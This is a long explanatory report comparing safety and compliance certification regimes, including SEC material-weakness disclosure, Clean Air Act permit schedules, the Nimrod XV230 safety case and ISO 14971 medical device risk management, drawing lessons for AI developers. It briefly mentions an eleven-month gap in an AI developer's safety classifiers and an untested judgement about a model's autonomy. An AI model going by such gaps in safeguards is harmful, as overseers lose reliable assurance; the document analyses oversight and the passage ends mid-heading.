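In 2007 the SEC added to its rules a definition of a material weakness as a deficiency, or combination of deficiencies, in a company's controls that creates a "reasonable possibility" that a material error in the accounts will not be prevented or caught in time. If management finds even one, the company must disclose it and management may not conclude that the controls are effective, according to FindLaw's text of the SEC's disclosure rule.

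Suppose a manufacturer earns $40 million a year. One employee can enter an order, mark it as shipped and record the revenue without a second check, and the accounting staff think an error there could add $10 million to the year's profit before anyone noticed. Every sale in the books is real, and the company's other 200 controls work perfectly. The company still has a material weakness, and management must report that its controls are not effective, because the definition of a material weakness covers errors the controls could let through as well as errors that have happened.

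Management can call the controls effective despite smaller deficiencies, just as a defence contractor can pass with some one-point controls missing. Unlike the contractor's score, the SEC's definition of a material weakness covers combinations of deficiencies, so several small ones qualify if together they could let a large error through.

Management also cannot avoid judging its controls by saying it was unable to check them. Under the SEC staff's manual, as reproduced by the accounting firm PwC, management must conclude that the controls are either effective or not effective, and may exclude parts of the business only in a few narrow cases. If it could not examine a foreign subsidiary, it must decide whether that gap is serious enough to require a conclusion of "not effective". A similar rule for AI developers would have put more pressure on OpenAI, which judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked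 long-range autonomy although it had no robust test for that ability.

The SEC's *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) dropped the auditor's opinion on management's assessment of its controls and kept only the opinion on the controls themselves. Commenters split about evenly on the change. Opponents wanted auditors to concentrate on how management had reached its conclusion, because testing the controls again would duplicate work and raise costs. The SEC replied that an auditor who examined only what management had done might not learn enough to say whether management was right. The White House accord leaves open whether auditors of AI companies should assess the controls themselves or management's assessment of them.

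A company with a material weakness therefore has two duties, which it can meet or breach separately.

| What the manufacturer does | Duty to report truthfully | Duty to maintain effective controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the weakness | Met | Breached |
| Misses the weakness and reports effective controls | The report is wrong, but the officers may not have knowingly misstated anything | Breached |
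| Knows of the weakness and reports effective controls | Breached | Breached |

The entries in the last column follow from a literal reading of the SEC's rule that a company "must maintain" internal control. On that reading, a company is in breach from the time the weakness begins. In practice, a company that reports a weakness for a year or two and then fixes it can expect to hear little from the SEC about the underlying breach.

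### How many companies reported in time

The system warns investors only if companies report their weaknesses before the accounts turn out to be wrong. It is hard to measure how often they do, because outsiders cannot see a weakness that a company hides. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, addressed this problem by studying companies that had later corrected, or "restated", their accounts and whose errors could be traced to weak controls. They then checked the control reports that the companies had published alongside the faulty accounts.

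Rice and Weber write in their summary of the study that only 32.4% of the companies had reported a material weakness at the time. The others had told investors that their controls were effective, and their auditors had not reported the weaknesses either. The share of companies reporting weaknesses fell over the study period. This result supports the SEC's earlier concern that a decline in reported weaknesses might not mean that controls were improving.

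The incentives of managers and auditors seem to partly explain why some companies didn't report weaknesses. Companies were less likely to report if they needed to raise money, were larger, or paid their auditors more for non-audit services. An auditor that also sells a client tax advice has more to lose by upsetting that client. Companies were more likely to report if they were in poor financial health, had a record of control problems, or had recently changed their managers or auditor. New managers and auditors can report a weakness without admitting their own mistake.

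Research on the first year of section 404 supports the same conclusion. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* compared 56 companies that reported weaknesses only in amended reports for 2004 with 344 that did so in their original reports. The companies that reported late tended to be larger, to use one of the four biggest audit firms, and to spend a higher share of what they paid that firm on services other than auditing.

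Many of the executives who reported no weakness may not have known about one, since a weakness is easier to recognise after it has caused an error. The 32.4% figure therefore does not mean that two-thirds of executives lied. Rice and Weber tried to separate the factors that affect finding a weakness from those that affect disclosing it, but an outsider can rarely tell whether a particular company failed to find a weakness or failed to disclose it.

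Rice and Weber also warn that their findings may not apply to companies whose weaknesses never led to a restatement. Studying only restating companies could make reporting look rarer than it is. Suppose 1,000 companies have a material weakness and half of them report it. Reporting prompts repairs, so only 4% of the reporting companies later restate their accounts, compared with 10% of the rest. That gives 20 restatements from the first group and 50 from the second. A researcher who studied only those 70 companies would find that 29% had reported their weakness, although the true figure was 50%. There is also a bias in the other direction, because the sample leaves out companies that hide a weakness and never get caught. The study is strong evidence that investors in restating companies seldom got a warning, but weaker evidence about how candid companies are in general.

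The warnings that companies do give seem to be useful. A later study by Ege and colleagues, publicised by the American Accounting Association (2017), linked reported weaknesses to financial fraud that was discovered later. Ege suggested that this link might explain why some companies are reluctant to report, and said it should give regulators another reason to penalise those that don't. He would not say whether it justified keeping the requirement for an auditor's opinion, because the study had not looked at the costs.

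### Whether candour paid

If regulators and shareholders punished companies for hiding weaknesses, more companies would presumably report them. In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) looked for signs of such punishment and found the opposite. They studied 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004, when section 404 took effect, and the end of 2010. Only 134, about 20%, had reported material weaknesses beforehand. Of the other 525, 314 acknowledged weaknesses when they restated.

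Companies that had reported a weakness in advance generally fared worse than those that had not. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, they were about 6% more likely to face SEC enforcement and 5 to 10% more likely to face class-action lawsuits. They were also 15 to 26% more likely to replace their chief executive or finance chief within a year, and 6 to 9% more likely to change their auditor. These figures allow for the size of the error, how long it lasted and how the stock market reacted. The pattern persisted among companies with signs of deliberate misstatement.

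Rice and colleagues think a warning deprives managers of an excuse. An executive who described a problem in last year's annual report cannot claim, as one who said nothing can, to have been unaware of it. The earlier report also helps the SEC identify cases it is likely to win. Weber said he was only mildly surprised that silent companies escaped punishment, and much more surprised that companies were punished after disclosing their problems.

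Rice and colleagues describe their evidence on SEC sanctions as weaker than the rest. A new finance chief or auditor may be part of the repair rather than a punishment. Of the silent companies, 211 never acknowledged a weakness even in hindsight, and some of them may have had nothing to report. The most important limit is that every company in the sample restated its accounts. The comparison therefore leaves out companies that reported a weakness, fixed it and never published a wrong figure, although they probably gained the most from being candid. The study shows that an early warning counts against a company that later restates its accounts, but it cannot show whether reporting leaves companies worse off overall.

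An executive deciding what to sign may well think mainly about what happens if things go wrong, and in that case the incentives favour not reporting weak controls. Rice and colleagues want the SEC to enforce the rule more strictly against companies that wrongly call their controls effective. They concede that this would be hard, because judging controls involves so much discretion that an executive can usually defend a wrong conclusion as honest.

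### Seven to ten years of disclosure

In January 2019 the SEC penalised four companies for failing to maintain internal control. It relied on the companies' own reports, which had been candid for years. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb pointed out that the SEC did not charge any of them with making a false statement.

| Company | Years with disclosed material weaknesses | When it fixed them | Penalty |
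|---|---|---|---|
| Grupo Simec, a Mexican steelmaker | Ten, 2008 to 2017 | Still working on them in January 2019 | $200,000, and it had to hire an independent consultant |
| Lifeway Foods, a dairy company | Nine, 2007 to 2015, then a combination of lesser deficiencies in 2016 | By the end of 2017 | $100,000 |
| Digital Turbine, a mobile software company | Seven, fiscal 2011 to 2017 | By March 2018 | $100,000 |
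| CytoDyn, a drug developer | Nine, 2008 to 2016 | By May 2017 | $35,000 |

The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. SEC (2019) indicates how little the disclosures had achieved. CytoDyn had published almost the same boilerplate paragraph nine years in a row. Lifeway announced three restatements from fiscal 2012 onwards, so its investors had suffered from actual errors as well as the risk of them. In a separate breach, Lifeway and Grupo Simec had each failed for two years to complete the required evaluation of their controls.

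Melissa Hodgman, an associate director of enforcement at the SEC, said that disclosure "is not enough without meaningful remediation". The companies had been required to maintain controls all along, and their disclosures had never suspended that duty. The cases showed that the SEC would sometimes enforce it against a company that had truthfully reported its failure.

The SEC's four cases do not show how long a company can safely rely on disclosure. The shortest run of disclosures was seven years. The SEC's staff had contacted all four companies before it brought charges, and each then took months or years to finish its repairs. A company in its third year of disclosing the same weakness can infer that it is probably safe for now, but not when that will change. Defence contractors, by contrast, have a fixed limit of 180 days.

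The penalties were also too small to make delay expensive. For each year of disclosed weakness, CytoDyn paid less than $4,000 and Grupo Simec paid $20,000. Employing a qualified accountant for a year costs more than either amount. Delay also brings legal fees, bad publicity and wary investors, but a small company could still conclude that fixing its controls would cost more.

A single deadline would not suit every company, because some weaknesses take much longer to correct than others. One company might correct a weakness like the manufacturer's in a week by requiring a second signature, while another might have to replace the accounting software in thirty countries. A regulator could still let each company propose its own dates and then hold it to them, roughly as air pollution law in the United States does.

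### Certifying an application for an air permit

Under Title V of the Clean Air Act, large sources of air pollution such as refineries, power stations and paper mills need an operating permit. The permit sets out in one document the requirements that apply to the plant. State agencies issue most of these permits under rules from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A permit usually lasts up to five years.

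A "responsible official" of the company must certify the permit application and every later report. eCFR's *§ 70.5 Permit applications* requires the official to state that, "based on information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry", the contents are "true, accurate, and complete". This is stricter than Sarbanes-Oxley, which relies on the officer's knowledge. A plant manager who never asked the engineers about the emissions data has not made a reasonable inquiry and cannot truthfully sign, even if the manager believes every number. If the company later learns that it omitted a relevant fact or got one wrong, it must promptly correct the application.

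An application is complete if it contains all the required information, including whether the plant meets each requirement that applies to it. A plant that violates three limits can therefore file a complete application if it reports the violations. Leaving out an emission point makes the application incomplete, even if the plant meets every limit. A plant that submits a complete application on time can generally operate without a permit while the agency considers it. If the agency doesn't say within 60 days that something is missing, the application normally counts as complete.

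The rule requires the official to give "a certification of compliance with all applicable requirements", which the official of a plant in violation cannot honestly do. Since the rule also requires the company to describe any noncompliance, the official presumably certifies compliance except for what the company has described. The affirmation that defence contractors sign has much the same flaw.

### A schedule that excuses nothing

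Each application must contain a compliance plan. For requirements that the plant already meets, the company only has to state that it will continue to meet them. For requirements that take effect later, it states that it will meet them on time. For requirements that it is violating when the agency issues the permit, it must explain how it will comply and file a schedule of compliance that includes "an enforceable sequence of actions with milestones".

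A hypothetical paper mill's boiler emits 120 pounds of sulphur dioxide an hour, against a limit of 80. The state issues the mill's permit on March 1, with a schedule requiring it to order a scrubber by April 1, install it by September 1 and pass an emissions test by December 1. At least every six months, the mill must send the state a certified progress report. In it, the mill must list when each milestone was due and when it was met, explain any date it missed or expects to miss, and describe what it is doing about the delay.

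This plan of action is more binding than most because its dates are terms of the mill's permit. The mill cannot quietly move them, as an AI developer can move dates in a voluntary roadmap. If a court or an agency has already ordered the mill to install the scrubber, the schedule must be at least as strict as that order, so the mill cannot use its permit application to get easier terms.

Under the rule, the schedule also "shall be supplemental to, and shall not sanction noncompliance with" the requirements behind it, where "sanction" means approve. The mill's limit therefore stays at 80 pounds. Even if the mill meets every milestone and comes into compliance on December 1, it has violated the limit on each of the 275 days since March 1 on which the boiler ran above it. Installing the scrubber late would violate the schedule too.

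Other provisions block the obvious ways to avoid this. eCFR's *§ 70.6 Permit content* lets a state include a "permit shield", which treats a plant that follows its permit as complying with the underlying law. But the shield does not cover violations that occurred before or when the state issued the permit, so it would not protect the mill from liability for the boiler. The mill also cannot argue in court that complying would have meant shutting down the boiler. Federal officials and members of the public can enforce the permit too, so a neighbour may sue even if the state is willing to wait for the scrubber.

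A company that accepts such a schedule admits a violation in writing and gets no immunity, but it still has some reason to be honest. It gets a permit, a settled route back to compliance and probably a more patient regulator. Immunity would reward delay. If a schedule suspended the limit, a mill could save money by putting off its scrubber until the permit came up and then negotiating a generous timetable, while a competitor that had bought one on time would have paid for nothing.

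Honesty is also easier to enforce at a mill than in a finance department. The permit requires regular monitoring, the company must keep the data for at least five years, and inspectors may enter the plant and take their own samples. An official who falsely certified that the boiler met its limit would be contradicting the mill's own instruments. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly make a false certification or to omit material information. Most claims about the safeguards on AI models fall between these two cases. An outsider could measure how often a filter blocks a set of test requests, but deciding whether a safeguard is adequate takes judgement, as it does with accounting controls.

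The requirement for a schedule may never apply to a control that keeps failing and recovering, although repeated failure suggests a deeper fault than a single long failure does. Louisiana Law Blog describes a petition over a waste-burning plant in Camden County, New Jersey. A citizens' group argued that the plant's permit needed a schedule because the state had taken eight enforcement actions against it in 2003 over problems with its electrostatic precipitator, a device that removes dust from exhaust gas. The EPA indicated that a schedule is necessary only if the plant is in "ongoing noncompliance" when the permit is issued.

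### Reporting on the whole year

The annual certification partly fills that gap. At least once a year, the responsible official must say how the company checked each term of the permit, identify every deviation, and state whether compliance was "continuous or intermittent". The certification goes to the EPA as well as the state. If the mill's dust filter failed for six hours in July, the official must certify intermittent compliance with the dust limit and list the failure. The mill must also report each deviation promptly when it happens, with its probable cause.

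Under Sarbanes-Oxley, by contrast, management's yearly conclusion describes the controls on the last day of the financial year, so a company that had a material weakness from January to November and fixed it in December can report that its controls are effective. It must still disclose important changes to its controls during the final quarter. A report that described safeguards only on a single date could omit an eleven-month gap like the one in Anthropic's classifiers. A certification that covered the whole period would have to include the gap if the company had found it.

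In 1997, the EPA stopped requiring officials to say in these certifications whether compliance was continuous or intermittent. It restored the requirement after litigation (Federal Register, 2003), but the same rule accidentally deleted a different sentence, which told companies to include any other material information they needed to avoid breaking the law on false certifications. The EPA proposed restoring that sentence in 2013 and did so in 2014. The Act's ban on omitting material information applied throughout the eleven years the sentence was missing.

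A plant's one real excuse for exceeding certain emissions limits is an emergency, meaning a sudden event beyond the company's control, such as a flood. To use this defence, the company has to prove that it was running the plant properly, took all reasonable steps to limit the emissions, and notified the authorities within two working days. A company that conceals the emergency therefore loses the defence. Bad design, poor maintenance and operator error do not qualify. The EPA abolished the defence in 2023 because it said the Clean Air Act did not permit it, but a federal appeals court rejected that reasoning in September 2025. EPA's *Rescission of Title V Emergency Affirmative Defense Rule* (2026) restored the defence on June 1, 2026.

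Once the scrubber works, the mill might emit 79 pounds of sulphur dioxide an hour, which may still worsen the air some of its neighbours breathe. Regulators judged whether that was acceptable when they set the limit at 80 pounds, so the official who signs the certification does not make that judgement.

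## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case signed with hazards still open

British military engineers usually have no fixed limit to check an aircraft against, unlike the official who checks a paper mill's boiler. They have to argue that the aircraft is safe enough, and somebody has to decide whether to believe them. After handover meetings in 2004, the Ministry of Defence accepted such an argument for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1969. About 40% of the hazards listed in the argument were still unresolved. Two years later, one of those unresolved hazards destroyed a Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people aboard.

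The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the Defence Secretary and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

### The fire

On 2 September 2006 the Nimrod XV230 had just refuelled in the air over Helmand. Haddon-Cave (2013) recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that a fire warning and a smoke warning went off within 90 seconds. The crew sent a mayday and turned for Kandahar, but the fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet.

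Fuel had touched the cross-feed duct, a very hot pipe that ran through a compartment called the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay. The Review concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and that the next most likely source was a leaking pipe coupling. The danger had built up as the manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, in about 1979 added an air-conditioning pack that drew on it, and in about 1989 installed permanent refuelling equipment.

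The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, discusses the loss in its safety case manual, *MASSC Issue 3*. The manual says it is at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft broke. The duct was designed to be hot, and the valve that released the fuel worked as intended. Checking each part for faults would therefore probably not have revealed the danger. Finding it required asking what each part could do to its neighbours, which a safety case is supposed to make engineers do.

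### Three organisations and one list

Regulations from September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in 2001 and lasted until 2005. BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that designed the aircraft, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team managed the work and carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

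The Review describes the ministry's role more accurately than Haddon-Cave (2017) did in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, where he told nuclear engineers that the ministry had "entirely outsourced" the safety case to the manufacturer. The difference matters because the ministry's team made one of the worst mistakes.

Engineers give each hazard a numbered entry in a log. They classify the hazard by how likely and how severe the harm would be, and close the entry once they have shown that the controls are good enough. An open entry records that this work is unfinished. According to the Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log*, staff should never delete an entry, but should close and mark it if it no longer applies.

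BAE Systems left 40% of the Nimrod's hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were both, including the one that mattered, so between 40% and just under 70% had some unfinished analysis. Many of the open entries contained only a vague recommendation that somebody do "further work", which falls well short of a plan of action.

The Review found that at the handover meetings BAE Systems gave the misleading impression that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. The ministry was badly placed to notice because its team had delegated the project to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision and had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the work. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of BAE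 Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave said in a 2017 speech that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

The Review criticises both the ministry's team and QinetiQ for failing to read the reports properly, which implies that a careful reader would have found the open hazards. BAE Systems might have argued that its reports truthfully recorded what it had not done. But the people who signed relied on the meetings, which gave them a different impression. A ban on misleading statements, like California's for AI developers, could cover that kind of presentation.

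### Hazard H73

BAE Systems had listed the fire hazard from the hot duct as H73. Its progress through the paperwork was short.

| Stage | What happened to H73 |
|---|---|
| Analysis by BAE Systems | The company listed the hazard but did not assess it properly, and left it both "Open" and "Unclassified" |
| Handover meetings, 2004 | The company did not disclose how many hazards were in that state |
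| Acceptance | The ministry's team and QinetiQ signed off the company's work |
| Third phase | The ministry's team assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable" |

The third phase made the log less accurate. The entry for H73 was accurate while it was open, because nobody had shown that the fire risk was under control. When the team rated it "Tolerable", it gave later readers false reassurance and a reason to stop looking. In effect, the team treated unfinished work as a residual risk that it had weighed and accepted. A rule that only required the team to close its open entries would have encouraged this.

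The team also had a recent warning. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, and according to the Review this should have been a "wake up call".

George Baber, who had led the ministry's team, told the inquest that the assessors had rated an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", according to Army Technology. He conceded that they had made mistakes, and said it was a "fundamental design flaw" to put fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe.

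### Errors of fact and an old aircraft

The open hazards were only part of the problem. *MASSC Issue 3* lists several statements in the safety case that were simply wrong.

| Subject | What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Fire protection in the bay | A detection and suppression system reduced the hazard | The bay had neither |
| Use of the duct | It carried hot air only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
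| Insulation | It kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | It had gaps, some sections were bare, and some of it was in poor condition |
| Leaks from fuel couplings | One in a million flying hours | About 30 a year in 1988, and one a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

The leak figure, one per million flying hours, should have looked odd to anyone who compared it with maintenance records. A fleet of 40 aircraft flying day and night all year would log about 350,000 hours, so it would have one leak roughly every three years. The discrepancy would be smaller if the figure referred to a single coupling rather than a whole aircraft, but *MASSC Issue 3* still judges the figure far too optimistic.

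Errors like these are harder to catch than open hazards. A manager who asked for a list of unresolved entries would have found H73, but a false statement that the bay had fire protection looks like a solved problem. Only someone who knew the aircraft could have corrected it. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had that knowledge, but none of them took part in drawing up the safety case and few had heard of it. The full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

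The authors also missed one hazard altogether. Fuel released from a valve just in front of the dry bay could run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through joints. Earlier flights had shown that this could happen during air-to-air refuelling. A count of open hazards would have left it out, and the log would have been incomplete even if every entry had been properly closed.

All this rested on a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved thought they were documenting something they already knew. A long record is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than they assumed. Suppose a fleet flies 10,000 hours a year for 30 years without a certain kind of fire. We can then be 95% confident only that such fires occur less than once in about 100,000 hours, which is once every ten years at that rate of flying. The calculation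 also assumes that nothing changes, but the Nimrod had acquired new refuelling equipment, was getting older, and flew much more intensively from the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan.

Pressure to cut costs made it harder to question the assumption. *XV230 Chapter 13*, part of the Review, records that the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its output costs by 20% between 2000 and 2006, during a long series of reorganisations. Haddon-Cave quotes a former senior RAF officer as saying that ambitious officers had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 needed to be on top of their budgets.

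### How the organisations responded

Bob Ainsworth, then Defence Secretary, apologised again to everyone affected. In a Ministry of Defence statement, he said the Review had identified key areas "where we have failed in our duty". The government later accepted almost all of the Review's 84 recommendations.

BAE Systems was less receptive, by Haddon-Cave's account. *The Nimrod Review*, as quoted in the news report *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, describes BAE as "a company in denial" throughout his inquiry. He held its leaders responsible for failing to build a culture committed to safety and ethical conduct.

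The Review also singled out ten people for criticism: three managers at BAE Systems, three members of the ministry's team, two people at QinetiQ and two former heads of defence logistics. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports that Haddon-Cave accused Baber of a "fundamental failure of leadership" and of not taking reasonable care when he signed off the project. Public criticism is a kind of penalty, but it came about five years after the signatures. Haddon-Cave was kinder to the ministry as a whole. He rejected the coroner's remark that it had a "cavalier approach to safety" and blamed structure, culture and procedure instead of indifference.

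### "As low as reasonably practicable"

The ministry should have judged H73 by this British test, usually shortened to ALARP. The owner of a risk may reject a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The test is deliberately weighted towards safety, so a measure that costs somewhat more than it is worth must still go ahead.

For a measure that prevents deaths, the benefit can be written roughly as

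B = N × V × Δp × Y

where *N* is the number of people an accident would kill, *V* the value placed on preventing one death, *Δp* the reduction in the yearly chance of an accident, and *Y* the number of years the measure will last. The owner then compares *B* with the cost *C*. The test has no fixed ratio at which *C* becomes grossly disproportionate, so this remains a judgement.

With invented figures, suppose an accident would kill 14 people, the ministry values preventing a death at £2 million, and the fleet will fly for another ten years. The chance of a fatal fire somewhere in the fleet is 1 in 100 a year, and fitting extinguishers in the dry bays would halve it. The benefit is

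14 × £2 million × 0.005 × 10 = £1.4 million

If the extinguishers cost £3 million, about twice the benefit, the ministry would struggle to call the cost grossly disproportionate and should probably fit them. But if its engineers put the chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 a year, the benefit falls to £14,000. The cost is then more than 200 times the benefit, and the ministry can justify not fitting them. A sound ALARP decision therefore depends on an accurate hazard analysis, and the Nimrod team's analysis assumed a leak rate that was far too low and an extinguisher that did not exist.

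Under ALARP, a company has to keep reducing a risk as long as it is reasonably practicable to do so, even if it has already met its numerical targets. Guidance from ONR, the British nuclear regulator, lists treating a met target as sufficient among the common mistakes in safety cases. A mill that emitted 79 pounds against a limit of 80 would satisfy its permit, but under ALARP its owner would still have to consider whether a better scrubber was worth the money. ONR also warns against choosing a design first and adding the ALARP argument at the end.

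A risk can pass this test and still be too high if every measure that would reduce it is absurdly expensive. British military aviation therefore also requires the remaining risk to be "tolerable". Under *MASSC Issue 3*, the operating duty holder, the officer responsible for operating the aircraft, must confirm that both conditions are met and weigh the remaining risk against the benefit of flying. (Regulators of medical devices ask for a similar judgement.) The duty holder makes a safety statement before operations begin and repeats it every year. Under the manual, each weak safeguard needs an explanation of why the risk is tolerable, who owns the safeguard, and how that person will be held to account.

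This is a considerable improvement on the Nimrod arrangements, in which a project team settled the outstanding hazards among themselves, but the judgement is still difficult. The Nimrod's hot duct beside the fuel couplings was a hazard created by neighbouring systems. AAPWG, a British military working group on ageing aircraft, notes that it is difficult to show that such risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) on older types, because many entered service before engineers had an established method for analysing them.

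### Paper safety and "risk cases"

Haddon-Cave thought the whole military safety case regime had strayed from its purpose and produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He listed a dozen common faults. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote the safety cases, and in some cases secretaries at consulting firms prepared them. The documents were too long, used language few people could follow, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether staff had followed the process but seldom whether the argument was sound.

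Most of these problems were already known. Lord Cullen, who investigated the Piper Alpha disaster, later led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice. In 2008, Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, described several traps in writing safety cases. One is the "apologetic" safety case, written after the design is final, which explains why something that does not quite work is acceptable anyway. Another is a diagram that claims engineers have dealt with every hazard but cites a hazard log that is much less reassuring.

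The Review recommended keeping safety cases but changing them considerably:

- The ministry should rename them "risk cases", so that authors start from the risks and do not assume safety.
- The services or the regulator should write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.
- Each type of aircraft should have one concise risk case, owned by the regulator and backed by a single risk register.
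- The official definition should become "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP".

A safety case is easier to sign honestly under the new definition than under the old one, which called for a "compelling, comprehensive and valid case that a system is safe". Kelly and his colleague John McDermid had argued for something similar. Because no system is absolutely safe and most enter service with some limitations, they wanted authors to claim that the risks are controlled and to indicate where more work is needed. A report on how well the risks are managed has a natural place for an entry like H73, which an author who has to prove that the aircraft is safe has a motive to play down.

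The ministry seems to have adopted the substance of the proposal but not the new name. Its current manual still calls the document a safety case, which the duty holder owns and the regulator reviews. This division is probably better, because a regulator that owned the argument would be reviewing its own work. The manual also requires independent assurance but lets those responsible choose who provides it, as long as commercial interests, colleagues or rank do not unduly influence the provider.

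Renaming the document would not have closed any hazards. ONR addresses open hazards more directly by expecting a safety case to identify every unresolved issue and give a timescale for resolving it. It also warns inspectors about companies that defer problems to a forward action plan with uncertain dates. Nobody had set a firm date for the "further work" on the Nimrod.

### Whether safety cases make anyone safer

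The Review concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. This is plausible because the engineers did find hazard H73. They missed the most likely route for the fuel, but making the duct safe would have removed the source of ignition wherever the fuel came from. However, Haddon-Cave knew which hazard had proved fatal. A better team in 2004 would have had to pick it out of a long list, with the XV227 rupture as its main clue.

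One well-investigated failure cannot show how often safety cases succeed. British regulators have wider experience, but it mostly concerns the quality of the documents. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, found assertions without supporting arguments, major hazards that nobody had identified, and safety cases without a clear owner. ONR describes a "good news culture" in which authors argue away their doubts. These findings explain how a safety case goes wrong, but they do not show whether sites with better safety cases have fewer accidents, so they do little to fill the evidence gap that Buhl and colleagues found.

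Disasters are too rare to settle the question quickly. Suppose an industry has one every ten years on average, and its regulator starts to require safety cases. Over the next 20 years the industry would expect two disasters if the requirement made no difference. The chance of seeing one or none by luck alone is

e⁻² × (1 + 2) ≈ 0.41

so a fall from two disasters to one would be weak evidence that the requirement had worked. Reforms also tend to arrive together. After the crash the ministry stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air and then rebuilt its system of regulation, so a later improvement in safety could not be credited to better safety cases alone.

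In *normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, the bacteriologist Hugh Pennington compares the Nimrod case with that of a butcher whose products caused an outbreak of food poisoning. According to the butcher's written safety plan, he cooled meat at a physically impossible speed, and the inspectors did not notice. The comparison is only an anecdote, but it suggests that any system is weak when people certify their own safety and reviewers do not check the facts.

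In 2017 Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" when properly used, but warned that they could become a comfort blanket. *MASSC Issue 3* points out that having a safety case does not in itself reduce risk, and that people become safer only when somebody acts on its findings.

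## Medical devices: declaring conformity with risks that cannot be removed

The Nimrod team rated a hazard "Tolerable" before anyone had properly analysed it. Makers of medical devices also have to accept some hazards, because a needle sharp enough to give an injection can prick a nurse. But they may do so only after following a set series of steps, and they must tell users what risk is left. A maker that has done this can sign an unqualified statement that its device meets the law.

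The steps come from ISO 14971, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices*, a review from June 2026, calls it the main risk management document that British and American regulators agree on. *Risk management*, from the British standards body BSI, finds no difference in content between the standard and the risk management rules in EU law.

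### One syringe, step by step

The current edition of ISO's *Medical devices* (2019) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It defines residual risk as the risk that remains after control measures "have been implemented", so a maker cannot call a risk residual while a control for it is unfinished.

Suppose a company designs a disposable syringe for vaccinations and expects hospitals to use 10 million a year. (All figures for this syringe are invented.) The company first writes a plan that limits acceptable risk to 0.5 serious harms a year from any one hazard and 1 from all hazards together. ISO requires the maker to set objective criteria like these but does not specify an acceptable level of risk.

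The company then lists the hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse. One is the used needle, which becomes dangerous when a nurse handles the syringe with the needle exposed, because a prick may cause an infection. The company estimates that one injection in 5,000 leads to a prick, or 2,000 pricks a year, and that one prick in 1,000 causes a serious infection. That gives two serious infections a year, four times the limit for a single hazard.

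Makers often lack figures this good. *Using Medical Device Standards for Design and Risk Management* describes a common substitute, in which the maker ranks probability and severity, multiplies the two ranks, and sorts the results into acceptable, borderline and unacceptable. According to *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, the maker must set the boundaries in its plan beforehand, so it cannot move them after seeing the results. The method is crude because, on five-point scales, a very rare death and a very frequent bruise both score 5.

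The maker must then apply controls in a set order, first making the design safer, then adding protective measures against any remaining danger, and only then relying on warnings and training.

| Control | Effect | Pricks a year | Serious infections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2,000 | 2 |
| Safer design: the needle retracts when the nurse presses the plunger fully | Prevents 80% | 400 | 0.4 |
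| Protective measure: a hinged cap in case the needle fails to retract | Prevents half of the rest | 200 | 0.2 |
| Information: instructions and training | Prevents a tenth of the rest | 180 | 0.18 |

Without the set order, the company might have begun with the instructions, which are cheapest. If they prevented a tenth of the original pricks, 1,800 would remain. Unlike the retracting needle, instructions work only if a busy nurse has read and remembers them.

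The retracting needle alone brings infections below the limit of 0.5, but meeting the limit is not enough. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires makers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which means as far as they can without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. That definition does not mention cost, so as written it is stricter than the British test of "as low as reasonably practicable".

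*First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304* explains that the company also has to show that each control works and check whether it creates new dangers. In one injection in 100,000, the spring retracts the needle too early, so 100 patients a year get only part of the dose. If one in 500 of them later falls seriously ill for lack of protection, the spring causes 0.2 serious harms a year. It is still well worth having because it prevents 1.6 infections, but it moves some of the risk from nurses to patients.

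### Weighing the risk that is left

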